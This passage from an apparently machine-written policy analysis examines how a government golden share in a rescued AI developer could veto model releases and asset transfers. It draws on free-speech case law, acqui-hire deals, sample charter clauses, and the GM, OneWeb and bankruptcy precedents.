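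The claim is stronger for a model's answers, since people use them to exchange ideas and have a right to receive information. In 2025, the first court to consider it said it was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage of a lawsuit over the chatbot maker's alleged role in a teenager's suicide. The parties settled before the court had to decide. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many such answers deserve protection.

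Even if the first premise is true, a veto can survive a free-speech challenge when it targets what a model does rather than what it says. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the unlocking. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that free-speech rules applied to the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States. It upheld the law anyway, relying on the government's fear that China would collect Americans' data. Refusing a release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks fits this pattern, unlike refusing one because of the model's political opinions.

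Legal writers disagree about how far such reasoning goes. Another Lawfare article calls the free-speech case against a Californian AI safety bill "quite weak", although its writers disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea. Lawfare has also published the opposing view, that courts should apply their strictest test to rules aimed at language models. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

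#### Can a rescue come with this condition?

The second premise is too broad. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar clinics from giving abortion counselling within a family planning programme it funded. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme.

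A veto looks more like the first case when it covers models trained with rescue money, and more like the second once the developer has repaid that money and trains new models with private capital. The free-speech argument therefore grows stronger as the firm recovers.

The government can reply, more basically, that a release veto is a lawful condition of a rescue if Congress could lawfully require every developer to get a licence for similar models. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut federal funding to universities whose law schools turned away military recruiters. It reasoned that Congress could make admitting recruiters a condition of funding because it could have required the schools to admit them directly.

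The developer's agreement to the veto would also count in the government's favor, though not always. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up the profits from a book he had published without doing so. In 2019, however, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a settlement in which a Baltimore woman had promised not to discuss her claim of police abuse. The judges found that the public interest in free criticism outweighed the city's reasons for wanting her silence. A developer with good lawyers could not easily claim to have misunderstood a charter, but the government would still need a serious reason for holding it to the promise.

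So the conclusion does not follow for every veto. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably accept a system of official approval for models even if the First Amendment applied. A veto with named dangers, a short deadline and access to a judge has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. One that lets a minister refuse for any reason would be at serious risk of being struck down if a court found that releases are speech. Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights whatever the courts decide, and doing the same for a golden share has very little downside.

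### Profit and politics

A rescuing government that also holds ordinary shares or warrants will profit from the releases it judges, and warrants can distort its judgement more than shares do. Suppose the Treasury holds warrants that expire soon after a planned launch and allow it to buy 50 million shares at $100 each. The shares trade at $95. They will rise to $115 if the launch goes well and fall to $75 if the model causes a disaster, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

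If a launch is equally likely to raise the share price from $95 to $115 or lower it to $75, an ordinary shareholder gains nothing on average from the release. The Treasury's warrants would be worth about $750 million if the launch succeeds and nothing if it fails, or about $375 million on average. If the Treasury blocks the release and the price stays at $95, the warrants expire worthless. This gives the Treasury a financial reason to approve the release, so the official who decides on releases should not manage the investment. An independent trust could hold the warrants, as one held the government's AIG stake.

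A president can still pressure both officials when the two jobs are separate. A writer in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June letter was revenge for Anthropic's insistence on limits to military use of its models. Mayer Brown finds support for the security concern in the public record, but nobody outside the government can tell how much each motive mattered. Conner imagines a president who gives only one political party early access to a new model, or who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

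Officials could also trade consent for favours. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions that restrict speech. R Street, another think tank, asks whether a government with a stake would bend models' answers and content policies to the president's wishes. A rescued developer would find such demands especially hard to refuse, because it needs the revenue from its next release more than a rich one does.

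Clause 4 of the sample forbids refusals based on opinions, but an official who wants a favour will not put the request in a formal decision. The terms should therefore require the developer to log every contact with officials about a pending release, including phone calls, and to publish the log within 30 days of the decision, with genuine security details removed. The Secretary should publish the reasons for each decision by the same deadline and with the same redactions. Approvals need reasons as much as refusals do, because a government that profits from a launch is more likely to err by approving it.

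## Drafting a veto over asset sales

A government may want to stop a rescued developer from handing over the assets it needs to build and run models, such as its computers and training code. A golden share can require the government's consent to such transfers, but a clause written for steel mills or gas pipelines does not suit assets that a company can copy.

### What a developer could lose

| Asset | How another company can get it | What the developer has left |
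|---|---|---|
| Weights | Purchase, licence or a copied file | Usually the original |
| Training code | Purchase, licence, a copied file, or staff who remember how it works | Usually the original |
| Training data | A copy, if the developer's contracts with its suppliers allow one | Usually the original |
| Data centres and chips | Purchase, lease, or seizure by a lender after a default | Nothing, or a lease |
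| Contracts for computing capacity | Transfer of the contract, or a new deal with the provider once the developer's contract ends | Nothing |
| Patents | Purchase or licence | The patent, if it only granted a licence |
| Staff | A job offer | Their files |

A company can give up some of these assets without selling them. Nvidia (2026) reported $30 billion of multi-year commitments to rent cloud computing as of April 2026, and said that this capacity might shrink or end early. A developer with similar contracts could let them lapse, and a rival could rent the same machines the next day. A veto over sales would not prevent this, so the government would also have to require the developer to keep a minimum amount of computing capacity, owned or rented.

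Patents do little to keep technology secret, because patent offices publish them. The government may still care who owns them, since a hostile buyer could sue the developer for using its own inventions.

### Why a factory clause fails

US Steel needs consent to close, idle or sell a production location. Restricting sales works for a mill because the seller cannot keep using it once a buyer takes over. An AI developer can keep using its weights after handing over a copy, which may fit on a single hard drive. If its charter only forbade it to sell the weights, it could still give a rival a copy under a $2 billion non-exclusive licence. The developer would still own the weights and could license them to others, but the rival would have the same model.

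A value threshold can widen the gap. US accounting rules generally treat research as an expense in the year a company pays for it, so weights that cost billions to train may have almost no book value. A developer could also include a free copy of the weights in a larger deal, and the transfer would then fall below any threshold based on price.

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* avoids this problem by basing control on use. Under the act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, or use it more than before. Its examples of assets include databases, source code and algorithms. In July 2022 the government used the act to block a licence that would have let a Beijing company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, *Publication of notice of final order*, 2022).

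A drafter could borrow this definition but would have to narrow it, because every chatbot customer acquires a right to use a model. The golden share should exempt customers who never receive the weights.

### Deals that left the company behind

Since 2024, several large technology companies have hired a start-up's leading staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, in deals that lawyers call "acqui-hires".

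| Deal | Price | What the larger company got | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all the staff, a non-exclusive licence and access to computing clusters | The company, its chatbot and ownership of its technology |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Two founders, a small group of staff and a non-exclusive licence | The company, its product and most of its 250 staff |
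| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | The chief executive, the president, other key staff and a non-exclusive licence | The company and ownership of its technology |

The Inflection deal is the best documented, because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft paid Inflection and its investors to waive legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged Inflection's credit line and agreed to lend back some of the engineers temporarily. The published decision omits the prices. The $650 million figure comes from Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), which says the companies presented the payment as a licensing fee.

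Microsoft argued that Inflection still controlled the future of its technology, since the company could develop it further or license it. The CMA was unconvinced, because AI models soon become obsolete without people who know how to improve them. Five months after the deal, Inflection announced that it would limit free use of its chatbot to reduce the strain on its chips.

Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant, transferred rights to its technology in two deals. Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google hired the founders and took a licence but no shares. Most of the staff reportedly stayed (SiliconANGLE, *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf*, 2025). Three days after Google confirmed its deal, Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf's intellectual property, product and brand (*Cognition acquires Windsurf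 after failed OpenAI deal, key execs join Google*, 2025). A veto limited to sales would have covered Cognition's purchase but not Google's licence.

The Groq deal shows that technology may account for little of a deal's price. Early reports put the total at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to separate assets. A veto that applied only to technology worth more than $3 billion would not have covered this $17 billion deal.

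Nvidia recorded goodwill from the Groq deal. US accounting rules allow this only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as more than a licence. In a letter to Jensen Huang, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) said Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". They also argued that Groq's technology would be worth much less to other licensees now that its key staff had left. Nvidia announced a processor that used the technology less than three months after the deal.

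### How regulators have responded

The CMA decided that it could review the Inflection deal because Microsoft had acquired enough to carry on part of Inflection's business. It added that hiring a team with the right know-how might be enough, even without other assets. But it cleared the deal in September 2024, mainly because Inflection had been a weak competitor. A rescued developer may be a weak competitor too, so merger law might not prevent the transfer of its technology when the government most wants to keep it.

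US merger law covers purchases of shares and assets, and companies must generally report deals worth more than $133.9 million before completing them. Companies often regard acqui-hires as exempt, so regulators may not learn of them until afterwards (MLex, 2026). In January 2026 Mark Meador of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that the agency could investigate unreported acqui-hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). By June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told MLex that the agency had become better at spotting these deals before they closed. The European Commission is encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires for review, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026).

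The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid antitrust review, and has been since shortly after the deal was announced, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers. No authority appears to have blocked or reversed any of the three deals in the table. A golden share would give the government a firmer power, because it could require the government's consent in advance, whatever a deal's effect on competition.

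A drafter could also copy a US merger rule, quoted by Warren and Blumenthal, that requires officials to disregard any device a company uses to avoid its reporting duty and to judge the substance of the transaction. A similar clause in the charter would be a useful backstop, but the government would have to prove why the company chose a particular structure.

### Other ways round a sale veto

An exclusive licence can transfer most of the benefits of ownership without a sale. Microsoft has held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, while OpenAI kept rights to commercialise it (Macfarlanes, *Open and shut*). A rescued developer that granted an exclusive licence without such exceptions might lose the right to run its own model for a hospital or emergency service.

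A developer could also move a data centre into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary's shares. Alternatively, the subsidiary could issue new shares. If it has 100 shares and issues 150 more to an investor, the investor owns 60% of it. Rolls-Royce's articles treat the loss of a material business in this way as a sale, and a developer's charter should do the same.

A loan secured on a developer's chips can lead to a sale later, because the lender can seize and sell the chips if the developer defaults. The British act does not automatically treat such a loan as a change of control, and officials have to consider how likely the lender is to use its rights. The golden share should require the government's consent before the developer signs the loan, while the government can still negotiate with the lender.

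A threshold also gives a developer a reason to split up its sales. With a $1 billion threshold, it could sell $3.2 billion of chips in four lots of $800 million without seeking consent. If the charter adds up all sales over 24 months, connected or not, the second lot needs consent because it brings the total to $1.6 billion. Rolls-Royce's articles add up only connected sales, so a company can argue that its sales are unconnected.

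### A sample clause

A clause for the rescued American developer might read:

> 1. Without the Secretary's written consent, the Company shall not let another person gain control of Major Assets worth more than $1 billion in total in any 24 months. Major Assets are data centres, chips, contracts for computing capacity, and patents.
>
> 2. The Company shall not let another person gain control of Core Assets of any value without that consent. Core Assets are the weights of Covered Models and the code and data used to train them.
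>
> 3. A person gains control of an asset by receiving a copy of it, or a right to own, use, copy or sell it, now or after a default. This includes licences and pledges. A person who gains more than half the shares or votes in a subsidiary gains control of its assets.
>
> 4. These rules do not apply to customers who use a model without receiving its weights, to hosts approved by the Secretary, or to chips that the Company replaces within 90 days with at least equal computing capacity.
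>
> 5. If a person takes a licence from the Company and hires more than 50 of its technical staff within a year before or after taking it, all payments to the Company, its shareholders and those staff count towards the value of the licence. The Company shall not waive any claim over the hiring without the Secretary's consent.
>
> 6. The Secretary may refuse consent only to protect national security or the continuity of public services, and shall reply with reasons within 30 days of a complete request. If the Secretary does not reply by then, the request is refused and the Company may challenge the refusal in court.

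The fixed threshold avoids the problem Rolls-Royce had when its net assets were negative. But it gets tighter as the company grows, since $1 billion is 1% of the developer's $100 billion value at the rescue but only 0.2% of a $500 billion company. The charter could let the Secretary raise the threshold without a shareholders' vote.

The hiring rule matters most for licences that do not include weights. If a rival paid $400 million for a patent licence and $2 billion to the staff it hired, the licence would count as a $2.4 billion deal and need consent. But a rival that hired the staff without taking a licence would not need consent.

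The clause does not cover a buyer who acquires all the developer's shares, because the developer would still own the assets. Covering such a purchase requires a separate ownership rule.

### A data centre for $3 billion

Suppose an investment fund offers the developer $3 billion for a data centre that is worth $2.6 billion to the developer. The sale is above the threshold, so the developer needs consent. It would also need consent to put the data centre into a subsidiary and sell 60% of the subsidiary's shares for $1.8 billion. It could sell 49% for $1.47 billion without consent, as long as the investor got no right to use or sell the data centre.

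The veto works well against the sale of a data centre to a fund, as Belgium's did for its pipelines. The building cannot be moved abroad, and a large property sale usually takes weeks, so the government has time to go to court. If the Secretary wants only to keep the computers available for public services, it may be enough to consent on condition that the fund leases the site back to the developer for 15 years.

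### A $2 billion licence and 200 departures

Suppose instead that a rival offers the developer $2 billion for a copy of its weights and plans to hire 200 of the developer's researchers. The developer needs the Secretary's consent to license the weights, whatever the price, and the Secretary refuses.

The rival can still hire the researchers. It could even divide the $2 billion among them, giving each $10 million. The developer would then lose its researchers and get nothing for its technology. The state would bear part of that loss, since its 20% stake would have given it an indirect claim to $400 million of the payment.

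The refusal would still keep the weights from the rival and leave it exposed to lawsuits if the researchers used the developer's trade secrets. Microsoft told the CMA it had taken the Inflection licence so its new staff could use their know-how without that risk. But researchers can use their general skills anywhere, and a team that built one model may be able to build another if it has enough computing power.

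A veto over resignations would not keep staff at the company. US courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

The developer could pay researchers to stay by promising each of them $4 million in shares, with a quarter vesting after each year of service. For 200 researchers, the plan would cost $800 million, and anyone who left after a year would give up $3 million. That might be enough to keep someone who gets a modest offer elsewhere, but probably not someone offered $10 million. The government should therefore also require the developer to keep written operating instructions and to train several people to run any model that a public service uses. This would keep existing models working for a time, but it would not replace the researchers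 who could have built better ones.

### A loan secured on weights

Suppose the developer wants to borrow against its weights. A lender expects them to fetch $2 billion in an open sale after a default and will lend half of that, $1 billion. The developer needs consent before it signs the loan, because the clause sets no minimum value for weights.

The Secretary might agree if the lender promises not to take a copy and to sell only to buyers on an approved list. With fewer possible buyers, the lender might expect just $1.2 billion from a sale and lend $600 million. The developer would have to find the other $400 million elsewhere.

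The lender should make these promises to the Treasury in a contract, because it is not a party to the developer's charter. If the developer broke the charter by secretly pledging the weights, a court might protect a lender who had not known of the restriction. Company loans are often secured on all the borrower's assets, so a developer could also pledge its weights without meaning to. The rescue terms should therefore require every new loan agreement to exclude the weights expressly. American lenders usually file public notices of their claims, which the Treasury could check.

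### What the veto costs in interest

The veto would have a larger effect on loans secured on data centres. Suppose a lender has lent $2.4 billion against the $3 billion site and expects to get all of it back if it has to sell. The veto rules out some buyers and delays the sale, so the lender now expects to recover only $1.8 billion. If the developer has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year, the veto adds an expected loss of

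5% × $600 million = $30 million a year.

To cover this, the lender would charge about 1.25 percentage points more interest. A company with $20 billion of similar loans would pay an extra $250 million a year, which would give it a strong reason to remove the veto once it recovered, or to rent computers from a company that could borrow more cheaply.

Model weights are poor collateral even without a veto, because they lose value quickly if nobody develops them further. A veto over weights therefore probably reduces a developer's borrowing power less than a veto over data centres would, although it also stops the developer from earning money by licensing copies.

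### A veto, a right to match or a penalty

For some assets, the government could choose a milder right than a veto. A right to match would let it buy the asset on the terms an outside buyer has offered. Under a penalty, the developer could sell but would have to pay a fixed sum. The table shows how each would apply to the data centre worth $2.6 billion to the developer.

| Offer | Flat veto | Right to match | $500 million penalty |
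|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion for the data centre | The state can block the sale, which costs the developer a $400 million gain | The state can buy the site for $3 billion | The developer refuses the offer, because the penalty exceeds its gain |
| $3.5 billion for the data centre | The state can block the sale, which costs the developer a $900 million gain | The state can buy the site for $3.5 billion | The developer sells, pays the penalty and gains $400 million |
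| $2 billion for a copy of the weights | The state can block the licence | The state can pay $2 billion, but must pay again to stop the next licence | The developer grants the licence if it is worth more than $500 million to it |

A right to match is fairer to the developer and its lenders than a veto, because they get the full price whoever buys. Private companies use similar rights. Macfarlanes notes that Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity. But outside buyers may not prepare an offer if they expect the state to take the asset. A developer might also get a friendly company to make an inflated offer for the state to match. Requiring each bidder to pay a large deposit would make fake offers riskier.

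A right of first refusal works badly for model weights because the developer can license them repeatedly. If five companies each offered $2 billion for a copy, the state would have to pay $10 billion to keep the weights from all of them, and a sixth company could still make an offer.

A penalty suits assets that the government can replace with money. If it can rent similar computers elsewhere for $500 million, a $500 million penalty covers the loss. The penalty should be a fixed sum, because one tied to the share price, like Intel's warrant, can become worthless in a second crisis. Even a fixed sum is hard to collect from a bankrupt company, and no payment would get the model weights back from a hostile buyer.

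The government should therefore keep a flat veto over any transfer of weights or training code, because a single transfer can do permanent damage. For most data centres, a right to match outside offers would protect the public at a lower cost to the developer, provided that Congress sets the money aside in advance. Otherwise, the Treasury could have 60 days to match a $3 billion offer without the funds to do so.

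## Testing whether each right outlasts the firm's recovery

A recovered developer can escape the state's vetoes without breaking its charter. The government might sell its shares and lose the rights that came with them. The company might merge into a new one whose charter contains no golden share. If it fails again, a bankruptcy court might sell its assets to a buyer that never agreed to any veto. Ministers can also give up a right in exchange for money or to end a dispute.

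### When the state sells its shares: General Motors

General Motors (GM) filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and the US Treasury took about 61% of the new company that bought its business. The Treasury also lent the new company money on terms that limited executives' pay, banned company jets and required GM to keep its US production close to a planned level.

GM repaid the loan in April 2010 but remained subject to the pay limits because the Treasury still held GM shares. The 2008 bank rescue law, which had funded the loan, imposed the limits for as long as the government had any investment outstanding other than warrants.

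| Right | When it ended | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on company jets and minimum US production | December 2012 | The Treasury gave them up when GM bought back some of its shares |
| Limits on executives' pay | December 2013 | The Treasury had no investment left |
| Votes | December 2013 | The Treasury had no shares left |

In the 2012 deal, GM paid $5.5 billion for 200 million shares, or $27.50 each. The total was about $400 million more than the shares' market value the day before. Sellers of such large blocks often have to accept a discount, so GM may have been paying partly for freedom from government control.

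After the Treasury sold its last shares on 9 December 2013, it had no more say over GM than over any other carmaker. In November 2018 GM announced that it would stop production at several North American plants, including its Lordstown, Ohio, plant. President Trump objected and threatened to cut GM's subsidies, but GM stopped making cars at Lordstown the following March and later sold the plant. When US Steel tried to wind down its Granite City plant in 2025, Trump had a written veto, and the company backed down within weeks.

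A golden share can avoid GM's outcome if its powers do not depend on the state's other holdings. If a charter lets the Treasury veto releases "while it owns at least 5% of the Company", the veto ends when the Treasury takes its profit by selling below that level. The Treasury can sell all its ordinary shares and still keep a veto that is attached only to the golden share, as Britain has done at Rolls-Royce since 1987.

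### OneWeb: a shrinking stake and a constant veto

OneWeb, a British company that provides internet access through low-orbit satellites, went bankrupt in March 2020. Britain and the Indian group Bharti bought it that year. Britain invested $500 million, according to the UK government's *OneWeb merger with Eutelsat* (2022). The government's *Ministerial direction for the purchase of OneWeb* contains the letters that authorised the purchase. A minister gives such a direction when the department's most senior official will not approve the spending alone.

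Britain received ordinary shares and a golden share in OneWeb. In September 2023 OneWeb became a subsidiary of Eutelsat, a French satellite company, and Britain exchanged its ordinary shares for shares in Eutelsat.

| Date | What happened | Britain's ordinary stake | Britain's golden shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2021 | OneWeb reported its expected ownership after Eutelsat's planned investment | About 24% of OneWeb, once the deal closed | 1 |
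| Late June 2021 | Bharti put in another $500 million | 19.3% of OneWeb | 1 |
| September 2023 | OneWeb joined Eutelsat | 10.9% of Eutelsat | 1 |
| December 2025 | Eutelsat finished raising €1.5 billion | 10.9% of Eutelsat | 1 |

The 2021 figures come from a regulatory filing by OneWeb and Eutelsat (2021) and a report by de Selding. Eutelsat (2025) gives the final position.

Britain kept its golden share in Eutelsat at no cost in 2025, but it had to buy more shares to keep its stake level. Kyle (2025), in *Eutelsat Investment Update*, told a parliamentary committee that the purchase would cost €163 million. Britain had about 51.7 million shares before the fundraising, which raised the company's total to 1,178 million. If other investors had bought Britain's portion of the new shares, its stake would have fallen to 4.4%.

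### What Britain can veto at OneWeb

Eutelsat's *Exemption Document to the Obligation to Publish a Prospectus* (2023) sets out the terms of the golden share, which it calls Share B. OneWeb needs Britain's consent to

- move its executive management, headquarters or centre of operations out of the UK
- change the security standards of its operations
- make agreements that could harm its ability to work with the governments of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand
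- sell products or services for use in defence or national security
- change the nature or scope of its business.

Britain can also order OneWeb to adopt particular security standards, which most golden shares do not allow. If OneWeb breaches Britain's rights and does not remedy the breach, the government can replace its chief executive or chair. This power would work well with an AI developer, because executives who could lose their jobs have a strong reason to keep model weights from leaking.

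If Eutelsat sells the group or lists its shares again, Britain can keep its golden share or receive securities with the same rights. The agreement also states that the group will run its low-orbit business, including the second generation of satellites, substantially through OneWeb in the UK. Without this term, Eutelsat could have left OneWeb with ageing satellites and put the new ones in a French subsidiary. Eutelsat may still do some of this work elsewhere, for example when a particular customer requires it.

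A takeover of Eutelsat would give Britain more power over OneWeb. The government can suspend the rights of any OneWeb shareholder it considers a threat to national security. Eutelsat is exempt, but only while it has not been taken over and its shares trade in Paris or London.

Britain's right to propose a director of Eutelsat itself was weaker, because it came from a contract between shareholders. Under the 2023 version, a shareholder normally needed 7.5% of Eutelsat to propose a director. If dilution took Britain below that, it could still propose one as long as it held the golden share and about 35.6 million shares, or 7.5% of the total just after the merger. But the contract would end if anyone acquired more than half of Eutelsat, so a takeover could end this right while strengthening Britain's position at the subsidiary. The shareholders agreed to negotiate a new contract as part of the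 2025 fundraising, so the rules on directors may since have changed.

### What the OneWeb case can prove

Britain's vetoes were still in force two years after the merger. Eutelsat's *Statutory Auditors' special Report on related party agreements* (2025) lists the agreement containing them as continuing in the year to June 2025. In July, Kyle wrote that Britain would retain its 2023 rights after the fundraising.

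In return for its money, Britain also got new promises from Eutelsat to keep operating in the UK and to give the government priority access to its low-orbit capacity for defence and security. That access depends on a further commercial agreement at normal market prices. A government that invests again can get terms it failed to get the first time, but only if the company needs the cash.

No public record appears to show Britain refusing consent or removing an executive. One of its softer rights makes Britain the preferred location for future OneWeb launches if it is commercially competitive, but this has had little visible effect. In September 2026 Eutelsat ordered 229 more satellites and gave two launches to the French company Arianespace, whose rockets fly from French Guiana, according to Boero (2026), in *Eutelsat commande de nombreux satellites pour OneWeb et fait deux heureux*. Britain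 has no site that can launch rockets of that size, so it could not compete and the right probably never applied.

OneWeb also had not recovered by the time of its merger. It lost $362 million on revenue of $31 million in the year before, and its new parent needed €1.5 billion two years later. The British government has lost more than £340 million on its investment, according to a Sunday Telegraph report cited in *UK lost £340m in OneWeb investment* (Forrester, 2026). OneWeb is therefore good evidence that a golden share can survive dilution and a merger, but Rolls-Royce better shows that one can survive a recovery.

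### How a merger can delete a golden share

Britain had a strong position in the merger because it held ordinary shares that Eutelsat wanted. If the US government had already sold its ordinary shares in the developer, it would have to rely on the wording of the developer's charter.

Delaware's class vote protects a golden share against charter amendments, but the state's separate merger rules do not require a class vote. A developer could therefore remove the Treasury's veto without changing its business by merging into a new, empty subsidiary whose charter has no golden share. The merger agreement would convert each ordinary share of the old company into one share of the subsidiary and give the Treasury $1 for its golden share.

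In 1998 Avatex, a company with little value left for its ordinary shareholders, tried something similar. It created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Avatex's preferred shareholders would have received ordinary shares, about 73% of the total, but lost their special rights, and some of them sued.

Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, ruled for the Delaware Supreme Court that a merger needed the approval of two-thirds of one series of preferred shares, because that series had a vote on any harmful change to the charter "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Veasey distinguished an earlier case about Warner Communications' merger with Time. Warner's preferred shareholders had a vote on harmful amendments but not on the merger, because their terms lacked those words.

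Veasey's opinion gives drafters a choice of three levels of protection:

| What the charter gives the class | Does it get a vote on a merger? |
|---|---|
| A vote on changes to the charter | No |
| A vote on changes to the charter "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, if the merger removes its rights and harms it |
| A vote on any merger | Yes |

Even experienced investors make this mistake. In 2002 the venture capital firm Benchmark could not stop a merger that weakened its preferred shares, because the shares' terms did not clearly cover mergers.

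Even the Avatex wording may not be enough to protect a golden share. The shareholders in that case accepted that they would have no vote on a merger that paid them off in cash. A fair cash payment may be an acceptable substitute for a private investor's share, but not for a government's golden share, because that share has almost no economic value and the public wants the veto. The charter should therefore require the government's consent to any merger after which the golden share would not continue with the same powers.

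The test should also cover reincorporation in another state. In 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted to move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. A developer could do the same, and its golden share would then depend on the new charter and the new state's law.

### A buyer with its own laboratory

A buyer can acquire all the ordinary shares without amending the charter. The golden share stays in place, and the developer still needs consent for reserved matters. But if the buyer is another AI company, it can use what it learned from the developer's researchers to train its next model in its own laboratory, and the release veto would then apply only to an ageing product line.

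OneWeb's terms deal with a similar problem by keeping the low-orbit business in the subsidiary. That works for a satellite network, which has its own equipment and radio frequencies. A large AI company would never agree to develop all its models through the firm it had just bought. A narrower rule could cover models that use the rescued developer's assets:

> 1. The Company shall not merge, convert into another kind of company or move its legal home without the Secretary's written consent, unless the Secretary will hold a share with the same powers in every successor.
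>
> 2. The Company shall not change or end the powers of the Golden Share without the Secretary's written consent, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise.
>
> 3. A person that acquires more than half of the Company's votes may not cast them until it promises the Secretary in writing to follow the Company's rules on releases and transfers for any model built from the Company's weights, code or data.

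The third rule uses voting rights as pressure because a charter cannot directly bind a buyer's other subsidiaries. In 1977, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted limits on a large shareholder's votes. The government would still have to prove that a new model used the developer's assets, which would be easy for a retrained copy but very hard for a model based only on the developer's ideas.

### Can a share block a bankruptcy?

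A government might want a veto over the developer's decision to file for bankruptcy, since a filing puts the government's other rights at risk. US courts disagree about whether such a veto is valid, and the answer depends largely on who holds it.

Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, defaulted on a secured loan. According to Gibson Dunn, in return for the lender's patience, the company issued it one share and changed its operating agreement so that every owner had to approve a bankruptcy filing. The company later filed for bankruptcy without the lender's consent, and the lender asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware to dismiss the case. Judge Carey refused in *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC* (2016). He called the arrangement "void as contrary to federal public policy" (quoted by JD Supra), because the shareholder with the veto was mainly a creditor and owed no duty to anyone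 but itself.

Intervention Energy's lawyers had relied on an Illinois case about a Michigan resort. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Invalidates on Public Policy Grounds a Golden Share Provision*, the judge in that case struck down a similar right because its holder had no express duty to consider the resort company's interests. Goffman and Okike (2017), in *A Golden Share and the Conflict Between Freedom of Contract and Federal*, note that Delaware lets a limited liability company such as Intervention Energy remove its owners' duties to it. A Delaware corporation, however, cannot waive the duty of loyalty.

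In 2018, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a bankruptcy case that a company had filed without an investor's consent. The company, a car rental business called Franchise Services of North America, had sold $15 million of preferred shares to a subsidiary of the bank Macquarie, and its charter required that shareholder's consent to a bankruptcy filing. An affiliate of the shareholder was also owed $3 million in fees (Carlson 2023, *Can “Golden Shares” and “Blocking Directors” Actually Prevent Filings?*), but the judges held that a genuine shareholder does not lose its right to vote against a filing just because it is also a creditor. They also found that this minority shareholder did not control the company and so owed it no special duties.

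Two years later, a Delaware bankruptcy judge took a harder line when preferred shareholders of Pace Industries, a manufacturer, tried to block its bankruptcy filing. The judge let the case continue even though the shareholders were not creditors.

A Treasury that had put $20 billion into a developer's ordinary shares would resemble Macquarie's subsidiary. If it had only lent the money and taken one golden share as a condition, it would be much more like Intervention Energy's lender. The Pace ruling makes the veto doubtful in either case, since an AI company incorporated in Delaware could file for bankruptcy there. If a court held that the veto came with a duty to the company, the Treasury would have to weigh the developer's interests against the security reasons for the veto.

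A drafter should leave bankruptcy off the list of reserved matters. A veto over it might be void, and even a valid one would not stop creditors from forcing the company into bankruptcy, which three of them can usually do together.

### What a bankruptcy court can sell

The larger threat comes after the company files for bankruptcy. Under Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a judge can approve a sale of the company's assets outside its normal business without a shareholder vote, often free of other parties' claims.

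The Treasury itself used this procedure at GM. The old company sold its best factories and brands to the new one, and the judge approved the sale within five weeks of the filing. The old company's shareholders got nothing and could not block the sale.

A golden share in a developer would probably be as powerless in bankruptcy as GM's old shares. A judge would be reluctant to let a share with no economic value block a sale that would pay the creditors. The buyer would get the weights and data centres, and the golden share would remain with an empty company. The holder could argue that the directors still need its consent, because state law continues to govern a company's internal decisions during bankruptcy. No US court appears to have decided this exact question.

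A loan secured on the weights would give the government a stronger claim, because a secured lender can generally use the debt it is owed to bid for its collateral. If the government is owed $5 billion, it can bid up to that amount without new cash. But it loses this right once the developer recovers and repays the loan, and it would not have it in a second crisis unless it lent again.

A better answer is a public law that applies to the assets no matter who owns them. When a broadcaster goes bankrupt, a buyer still needs the Federal Communications Commission's approval to take over its licences. The law that authorises the golden share could similarly forbid any transfer of the rescued developer's weights, including in bankruptcy, without the Secretary's consent. This would be a regulatory power rather than a shareholder's right, so it would not end when a court sold the business or cancelled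 its shares.

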